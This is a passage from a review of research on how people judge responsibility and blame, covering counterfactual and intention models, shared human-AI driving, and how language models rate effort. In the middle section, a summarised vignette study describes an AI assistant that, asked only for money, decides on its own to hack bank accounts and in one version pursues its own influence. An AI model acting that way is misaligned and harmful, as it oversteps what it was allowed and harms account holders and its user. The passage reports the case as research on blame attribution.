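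The fourth experiment did not support the idea for responsibility. Fifty people rated 24 policies of varying badness, and importance mattered just as much for the bad ones. This may be because the third experiment asked about responsibility for corporal punishment "being introduced in schools", while the fourth asked about responsibility for "the policy passing", which sounds more like a question about causes.

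The results did support the difference between responsibility and wrongfulness. With all ratings on a common scale, the weights for responsibility were 0.72 for importance and 0.09 for surprise. For wrongfulness, they were −0.06 for importance and 0.43 for surprise.

Surprise is only a rough measure of a dispositional inference because it has no direction. A surprising save and a surprising blunder suggest opposite things about a goalkeeper. Langenhoff and colleagues accept that inferring responsibility directly from surprise works for the votes they studied but not in general. They also point out that the model, awkwardly, assigns a person less responsibility for bad behaviour that everyone expected than for bad behaviour that came as a shock.

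How people judge an agent therefore depends a lot on where their expectation comes from. Gerstenberg and colleagues give the example of the basketball player Michael Jordan, who averaged about 30 points a game. If he scores 18 and his team loses, he has played badly by his own standard, though the same score would be good for almost any other player.

### Who else could have done it?

Comparing Jordan with other players means imagining someone else in his place. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) built a separate model around this idea in *If not me, then who?*. In their imaginary village, building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. Suppose the ship gets built, and the village has three other carpenters but only one other tailor. All three builders did an essential job, but the village could have replaced the carpenter more easily than the tailor.

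If the carpenter had been unavailable, the villagers would have asked the others one by one. The ship would have failed only if all of them had said no, so

replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where each p is the probability that one of the n possible replacements would have said yes. Three replacements who would each say yes with probability 0.75 give a replaceability of 0.98. With probability 0.25 each, they give 0.58. The model predicts that responsibility falls as replaceability rises.

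Each of the three experiments had 100 participants. Half rated craftspeople and half rated gears in a machine, where a gear of the same colour could replace a broken one. In the first experiment, the number of possible replacements ranged from zero to three. Ratings fell as this number rose, and the first replacement made the largest difference. The model's predictions correlated 0.99 with average ratings for craftspeople and 0.96 for gears.

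That result alone doesn't show that participants imagined replacements, because diffusion of responsibility and the structural model also predict lower ratings when there are more possible replacements.

The second experiment therefore varied how busy the other craftspeople were and how brittle the spare gears were. A craftsperson received an average rating of 63.3 when four replacements had time to help, and 69.5 when all four were busy. The number of replacements was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. But the difference is small on a 100-point scale, and a model that ignored replacements best fitted 17 of the 50 people who rated craftspeople.

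In the third experiment, participants also saw how available the actual contributor had been. They gave more responsibility to gears that had been sturdy and tended to give more to people who had been free, though the tendency for people was weak and uncertain. One established theory implies the opposite. It holds that a counterfactual matters more when it is easy to imagine, so a busy carpenter, who might easily have said no, should get more responsibility. Some participants explained that busy people would have put less effort into the ship. They were drawing conclusions about the contributor when asked about the contribution, which the replacement formula does not cover.

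These experiments included only successes, so they did not test blame. Wu and Gerstenberg expect the same pattern there, as in the familiar excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will". A neighbour who forgets to water someone's plants should seem less to blame if the other neighbours would have forgotten too.

### Influence and intention

In the cases so far, one person's action did not change what anyone else did. In life, people often affect outcomes mainly by influencing others. In 2023 a social media post by the singer Taylor Swift led to more than 35,000 new voter registrations, though her own vote counts no more than anyone else's. In *Responsibility for influencing others*, Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu (2026) tested how such influence affects responsibility in three experiments with 50 participants each.

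In the first experiment, five club members voted on a proposal that needed a majority. Sometimes one or two members could see another member's vote, and that member either knew the vote was visible or did not. The second experiment replaced the voters with five gears in a toy that worked if at least three of them spun. One gear could make others spin. In the third, a mentor advised one or more other members before everyone voted in private. Participants rated everyone who had contributed to the outcome from 0 to 10.

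| Role | Visible votes | Gears | Mentors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can influence others and knows it | 8.34 | – | 8.29 |
| Can influence others, without knowledge | 7.90 | 8.43 | – |
| Open to influence | 8.17 | 7.15 | 7.14 |
| Independent | 7.57 | 6.73 | 7.32 |

Influencers got more responsibility than independent contributors in all three experiments, although each had cast one vote or turned one gear. In two of the experiments, they got more when others followed them. A mentor's average rating rose from 7.86 when nobody took the advice to 8.47 when everyone did, and a gear's rose from 7.30 to 9.00. In the other experiment, where votes were merely visible, being followed made no reliable difference. Some participants thought that seeing someone else's vote gave the observer more power, which may also be why observers were rated so highly.

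Knowing about one's influence added 0.44 points in the main analysis, but this effect is less certain than the effect of influence itself. When Hu and colleagues ran a further analysis that allowed each participant to respond differently to the roles, only the differences between influencers and independent voters remained in the visible-votes experiment. The ranking of independent and influenced contributors was also uncertain in all three experiments.

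Knowledge presumably matters because someone who knows that others are watching can foresee the effect, and may even intend it. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg (2023) had already built intention into a model in *A computational model of responsibility judgments from counterfactual simulations and intention inferences*. In their animations, a red figure has ten steps to reach a star in a small maze, and a blue figure can help or hinder it by moving boxes. A later driving experiment builds on this line of work.

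The model simulates the red figure's journey 1,000 times without the blue figure to estimate whether the outcome would have been different. It also infers whether the blue figure intended to help or hinder, based on which goal better explains its moves. Responsibility is again a weighted sum of these two estimates.

In the first of two experiments, separate groups of 50 people judged the counterfactual, the blue figure's intention, its effort and its responsibility in 24 animations. The counterfactual and intention ratings together correlated 0.94 with responsibility, compared with 0.82 for the counterfactual and 0.84 for intention alone. In one animation, the blue figure pushes a box into the red one's path although another box already blocks the star. Participants thought the red figure would probably have failed anyway, but still held the blue one very responsible because it had clearly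 meant to get in the way.

### Why the formulas do not yet join up

All these models compare what happened with an alternative, and their results support at least some role for the causal step. The models differ in which features of the causal structure matter. Suppose that one policy needs five votes and gets all five, while another needs one vote and gets only one. Every vote in favour is pivotal. The 2013 criticality rule assigns more responsibility to a voter in the unanimous committee, because the policy could not pass without that person. Langenhoff and colleagues predict the opposite, because the lone voter caused the result alone.

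Their participants rated the lone vote 22 points more important, though the lone voter had also crossed party lines, which may explain part of the difference. But across the 170 votes, each extra person voting with the outcome lowered responsibility by almost 6 points when pivotality and surprise were held constant. Both rules were partly a response to cases where bystanders all fail to help, and they give the same result there. They give different results when people succeed, but none of these experiments compares the two rules directly.

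Adding the causal and personal factors together is also a convenience. Gerstenberg and colleagues believe that someone whose action could not have mattered in any possible situation should get no responsibility. A sum can't guarantee this, because the person would still get some responsibility if the action revealed enough about them.

The factors are also hard to separate. Wu and Gerstenberg describe a firefighter who runs into a burning building to save a baby. The firefighter is hard to replace because few people would have had the courage to do it, and that same courage makes the act admirable. A formula with separate terms for replaceability and character might count the courage twice.

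There is no separate formula for influence yet. Hu and colleagues compare average ratings by role, and the model of intention covers only two figures in a maze. The role of effort is also unsettled. In the maze, replacing intention with effort lowered the correlation from 0.94 to 0.82, but Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Actual or counterfactual?*, report that people judging collaborators consider both actual and counterfactual effort.

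## Blame when people and AI systems act together

The formulas so far apply in the same way to people and machines, and criticality and pivotality also predict judgments about mechanical devices. They may not carry over unchanged to AI systems, because an AI system, unlike a gear, can choose how to pursue a goal, and people may or may not think it meant to do what it did.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested this in five online studies with almost 700 people in the UK and the US. In most versions of their story, a widely used AI assistant hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. Participants rated each agent from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much it was to blame and how well it could foresee the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses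 would have been without that agent, so a low rating means the agent seemed necessary. Unlike the Triangle Game, these studies asked about cause and blame separately.

### Ordering a crime and asking for money

In Study 1, Brown asks the AI only to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself to hack the bank. On average, the 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45.

Study 2 varied how much the AI decided on its own. In one version, Brown orders it to break into the accounts. In another, he again asks only for money. In a third, he only mentions his political ambitions, and the AI concludes that money would increase its own influence.

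| | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI | Likelihood without user | Likelihood without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User orders the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 | 24 | 22 |
| User asks only for money | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 | 41 | 19 |
| AI chooses the goal too | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 | 48 | 29 |

The ratings for the ordered hacking are a problem for any model based only on difference-making. Brown's order and the AI's actions were both needed, so both agents were pivotal. The structural model therefore gives each a responsibility of 1, and each also has a criticality of 1. Participants rated the two about equally necessary (24 against 22) but blamed Brown 40 points more. They also rated Brown 20 points higher as a cause, so it isn't enough to reply that these models cover only causal responsibility and that blame depends on other things too.

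Adding intention helps, as it did in the maze experiments. Brown clearly intends a crime when he orders one, and the AI seems to intend one when it picks hacking as the best way to make money. But intention alone leaves it unclear why an AI that knowingly carries out a crime gets so much less blame than the person who ordered it.

### Swapping the roles

Study 3 reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. Together with Study 2, this gives an average blame rating for a human and an AI in each role:

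| Role | Human | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Carries out an order to hack | 87 | 47 |
| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Decides to hack, and does it | 94 | 74 |

People blamed the human more than the AI in every role. They blamed a human as much for obeying an order as for giving one.

Carro and Lagnado explain this by perceived autonomy. A person can refuse an order, so obeying it suggests that they share the aim. An AI that obeys seems more like a tool, so people shift responsibility back to its user. Carro and Lagnado contrast their results with a 2024 experiment by Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado in which both agents were human. Participants in that experiment generally saw the person who carried out the act as more of a cause than the person who instigated it.

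Autonomy is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect, because the researchers didn't ask participants how autonomous the AI seemed. In Study 1, 20% of participants' explanations for their ratings mentioned autonomy, while 26% mentioned intention or foreseeability. Autonomy also doesn't obviously explain why participants blamed the AI no more for choosing its own goal than for choosing only the means. Perhaps choosing to commit a crime is enough to draw that much blame, whatever the goal.

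The wording may also affect the ratings, since the story calls Brown "malicious" when he orders the hacking and calls the AI "rogue" when it does. Each version is a single story about one crime, and the human and AI figures in the table come from groups recruited for separate studies. Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that ratings of a hypothetical case may not match how people behave after a real one, and that people outside the UK and the US may judge differently.

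### Adding a developer, or splitting the AI in two

Study 4 added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Brown orders the hacking, the developer knew from its own tests that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where he asks only for money, the developer failed to test the AI properly. Study 5 left the developer out and described the AI as two components, a language model that plans the steps and a tool that carries them out.

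| Story | Blame: user | Blame: AI | Blame: developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking ordered | 87 | 47 | – |
| Hacking ordered, with developer | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Hacking ordered, AI split | 93 | 48 (language model), 50 (tool) | – |
| Money requested | 50 | 74 | – |
| Money requested, with developer | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Money requested, AI split | 28 | 70 (language model), 79 (tool) | – |

When Brown asked only for money, adding the developer lowered Brown's blame but had no reliable effect on the AI's. Splitting the AI lowered Brown's blame further. Total blame rose from about 123 to 187 with the developer and 177 with the split, so a fixed amount of blame was not simply being shared among more agents.

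Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility across the components, and compare this with overdetermination. The comparison doesn't fit well, because the language model and the tool do different jobs and neither robs the bank alone in the story. The structural model would therefore give each of them full responsibility without reducing Brown's. Brown also didn't seem less necessary after the split, since participants rated the likelihood of the losses without him at 31, compared with 41 in Study 2.

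Part of the fall may come from a change in the story. Participants in Study 2 were told that Brown wanted the money for a political campaign, but those in Studies 4 and 5 were not. Study 1 also left this out, and Brown's blame there was 45 instead of 50. Compared with 45, the drop to 36 with the developer looks modest, and it was only just statistically reliable to begin with. But the story in Study 4 also had Brown go shopping and leave the AI unsupervised, which should have raised his blame. The drop to 28 after the split is more convincing.

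The paper also reports that splitting the AI into a language model and a tool lowered its causal rating from 80 to 69. But 69 is the rating for the language model alone, and the tool was rated 78, so there is little evidence that people saw the AI as a whole as less of a cause.

Another result in Study 4 fits poorly with difference-making. When the story included the developer and the hacking was ordered, participants put the likelihood of the losses at 59 without Brown and only 24 without the AI. They may have assumed that someone else would have misused such a system. Wu and Gerstenberg expect people to blame an agent less if someone else would have done the same, but participants' blame for Brown stayed at 88.

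### Cars, air traffic control and therapy

Experiments in other settings have produced conflicting results about whether people blame AI more or less than humans. Much seems to depend on whether the human and the AI appear in separate stories or share a task.

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) described crashes to 198 people in one study and 317 in another. A human driver made the mistake in some stories and an automated car did in others. Overall, participants blamed the automated car slightly more for the same mistake, but the difficulty of the situation affected blame far more. In the second study, average blame was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones.

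Participants thought the automated car was more likely to make a mistake, so disappointed expectations, as in the Michael Jordan example, don't seem to explain why a machine gets extra blame. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard even while expecting them to do worse, but have no direct evidence for this.

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants considered crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car and both failed to intervene. They consistently blamed the machine less than the human. When both drivers were human, or both were machines, participants blamed them about equally, so the difference did not come from who was the main driver and who was the backup.

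In *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions*, Mei, Cannon and colleagues (2025) studied how 988 UK adults blamed humans and AI systems in driving and air traffic control. The AI was a tool, a trainee under human supervision or a manager in full control. Participants blamed the AI more than the human when it was a tool or a manager, but blamed the human more when the AI was a trainee. Carro and Lagnado cite this study as showing that people blame humans less than automated systems, but they don't mention the trainee exception.

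The exception supports their view that control matters, since the supervisor could have stepped in. The result for tools fits that view less well, because a tool has the least autonomy of all. However, in that version the human misjudged because the AI had miscalculated, so participants may have blamed whichever agent made the original mistake.

In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025) asked 298 participants about a patient who harmed herself a few hours after talking to a human or an AI therapist. Participants judged the human and the AI equally causal and equally to blame, whether the therapist had been caring, scripted or uncaring. But they blamed an uncaring human therapist much more than the person who had trained him, while they blamed an AI therapist and its developer about equally. People may see a closer link between a developer and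 its AI than between a trainer and a trainee, which would also fit the high ratings for the developer in the hacking story.

Some of the disagreement may come from what people believe about machines' mental states. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) suggest that people blame robots partly because they are willing to ascribe guilty mental states to them. Carro and Lagnado report that in Stuart and Kneer's farming story, people still blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision.

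People also blame the human for reasons other than control. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, report that people hold users of driverless cars responsible for accidents because they expect the users to foresee the risks, not because they think the users have more control.

### A model of a shared drive

These studies compare average ratings but don't use a formula to predict them. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg (2024) took a first step towards such a formula in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*. In their scenario, Jane and an AI share control of a car that must cross a small grid of streets to reach her workplace on time. Jane knows which roads are closed and the AI has information about where traffic is heavy, but neither has information about accidents. At some point the AI asks whether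 to switch drivers, and Jane decides who drives the rest of the way.

Fifty participants watched 16 failed journeys and rated Jane and the AI from 0 to 100. The journeys formed eight matched pairs. In each pair, the car took the same route and Jane made the same decision, but the opposite decision would have got them there on time in only one of the two journeys.

The model calculates Jane's responsibility by adding three weighted terms to a constant: how likely she was to make the opposite decision given what she knew, how likely that decision was to succeed, and the product of the two. It calculates the AI's responsibility by adding two weighted terms to a constant. The first is the chance that Jane would have arrived on time without any help, which counts only if the AI drove at some point. The second is the highest possible rating minus Jane's responsibility, so the AI's responsibility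 rises as hers falls.

The model's predictions for Jane correlated 0.83 with the average ratings. A simple rule based on how many steps she had driven correlated 0.38, or 0.54 with the number of obstacles included. For the AI, the simple rule was more accurate than the model, with a correlation of 0.96 compared with 0.64. People seem to have judged Jane partly by what she could have done and the AI mainly by what it did, though ratings of the AI varied little between journeys.

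The evidence that counterfactual outcomes affected ratings of Jane is weaker than the 0.83 suggests. Within the matched pairs, participants held her about 6.5 points more responsible when the opposite decision would have worked, but the plausible range was −0.75 to 13.78. Most of the model's accuracy came from how expected the opposite decision was, so participants cared more about whether Jane had decided sensibly than about whether the alternative would have worked. Participants also varied a lot, and the simple rule best fit the ratings of Jane for 21 of the 50, while the full model did for only three.

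It is also unclear whether participants treated the AI differently because it was an AI. Jane decided whether to switch and the AI only assisted, which could also explain the difference. A version with a human assistant would help separate the two explanations, but Tsirtsis and colleagues did not run one.

### Language models as judges

Language models now sometimes help people evaluate colleagues, so how the models judge responsibility matters too. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 on 55 scenarios from an imaginary game show in which two contestants try to lift a box. Each contestant applies a force equal to their strength times their effort, which is the percentage of their strength they use. They succeed if their combined force at least equals the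 box's weight.

Suppose one contestant has a strength of 10 and makes 30% effort, while the other has a strength of 5 and makes 60% effort. Each applies a force of 3, so they fail to lift a box that weighs 8. People blame the stronger contestant more for not trying harder. The language models tended to blame contestants about equally when they had applied the same force.

The model that best fit people's ratings averaged the effort a contestant made with how easily each of the two contestants could have changed the result by making a different effort. It correlated 0.92 with their ratings for failures and 0.90 for successes. Force alone was the best overall predictor of all three language models' ratings, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.82 for GPT-4. When asked to assign bonuses instead of blame or credit, people again rewarded effort, while the language models rewarded force.

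Xiang and colleagues extended the responsibility test to ten models by adding GPT-3.5, four Llama models (3.1 8B, 70B and 405B, and 3.3 70B) and two Qwen2.5 models (7B and 72B). The gap between people and language models appeared mainly for failures. GPT-4's ratings correlated 0.90 with people's for successes but only 0.46 for failures. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Qwen model tended to blame contestants more if they had applied more force. Larger models were generally closer to people on failures, but force was still the best predictor for most of them. The larger Qwen model was an exception, which force and the combined model fitted about equally well.

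The reason for this is unknown. The models may have been poor at imagining alternatives, or may not have treated them as relevant. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier and had to answer immediately with a number. Newer models may well differ, especially those that reason through a case before answering.

### An illustration: two reviewers and a missed error

The earlier formulas can be applied to a common arrangement that none of these experiments tested. Suppose an AI agent checks a piece of work, a human reviewer checks it again, and both miss an error that either could have caught. Catching errors is a disjunctive task, so both are pivotal and the 1/(N + 1) rule gives each a responsibility of 1. But they are substitutes, so the 2013 rule gives each a criticality of only 1/2. With a second human reviewer, all three are still pivotal, but criticality falls to 1/3.

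If criticality has a weight of 0.6 and the constant is ignored, each reviewer's responsibility falls from 0.70 to 0.60. So adding reviewers may reduce how much people blame each of them, even though any one of them could have prevented the harm. Reviewers may also feel less responsible, as bystanders in a group do, and check less carefully.

Adding reviewers can still reduce errors. If each reviewer independently catches half of all errors, adding a third cuts the share that gets through from 1/4 to 1/8. The benefit shrinks if reviewers rely on one another. Giving each reviewer a separate part to check would make each one essential for that part, but nobody else would catch what they missed.

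The formulas also give the AI and the human equal responsibility. This prediction is probably wrong, because the experiments on shared cars suggest that people would blame the human more.

Whether people *should* blame the driver is a separate question. People are bad at supervising automation for long periods. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* explains that their attention drifts and that they need time to work out what is happening before they can take over. TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* reports that participants in that research mainly blamed the driver even though they recognised this difficulty. The researchers call this mismatch a "culpability gap".

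The "responsibility gap" is the worry that nobody can fairly answer for what a sufficiently autonomous AI does. Carro and Lagnado argue that their results run counter to it, because participants still held the human user and the developer responsible. This shows that people readily find a human to blame, but not that the human deserves it. Courts often rely on common-sense ideas of causation, so these intuitions may well influence how judges and juries treat a reviewer who missed an error. A legislator deciding who should be liable would also have to consider whether the reviewer had a realistic chance of catching it.
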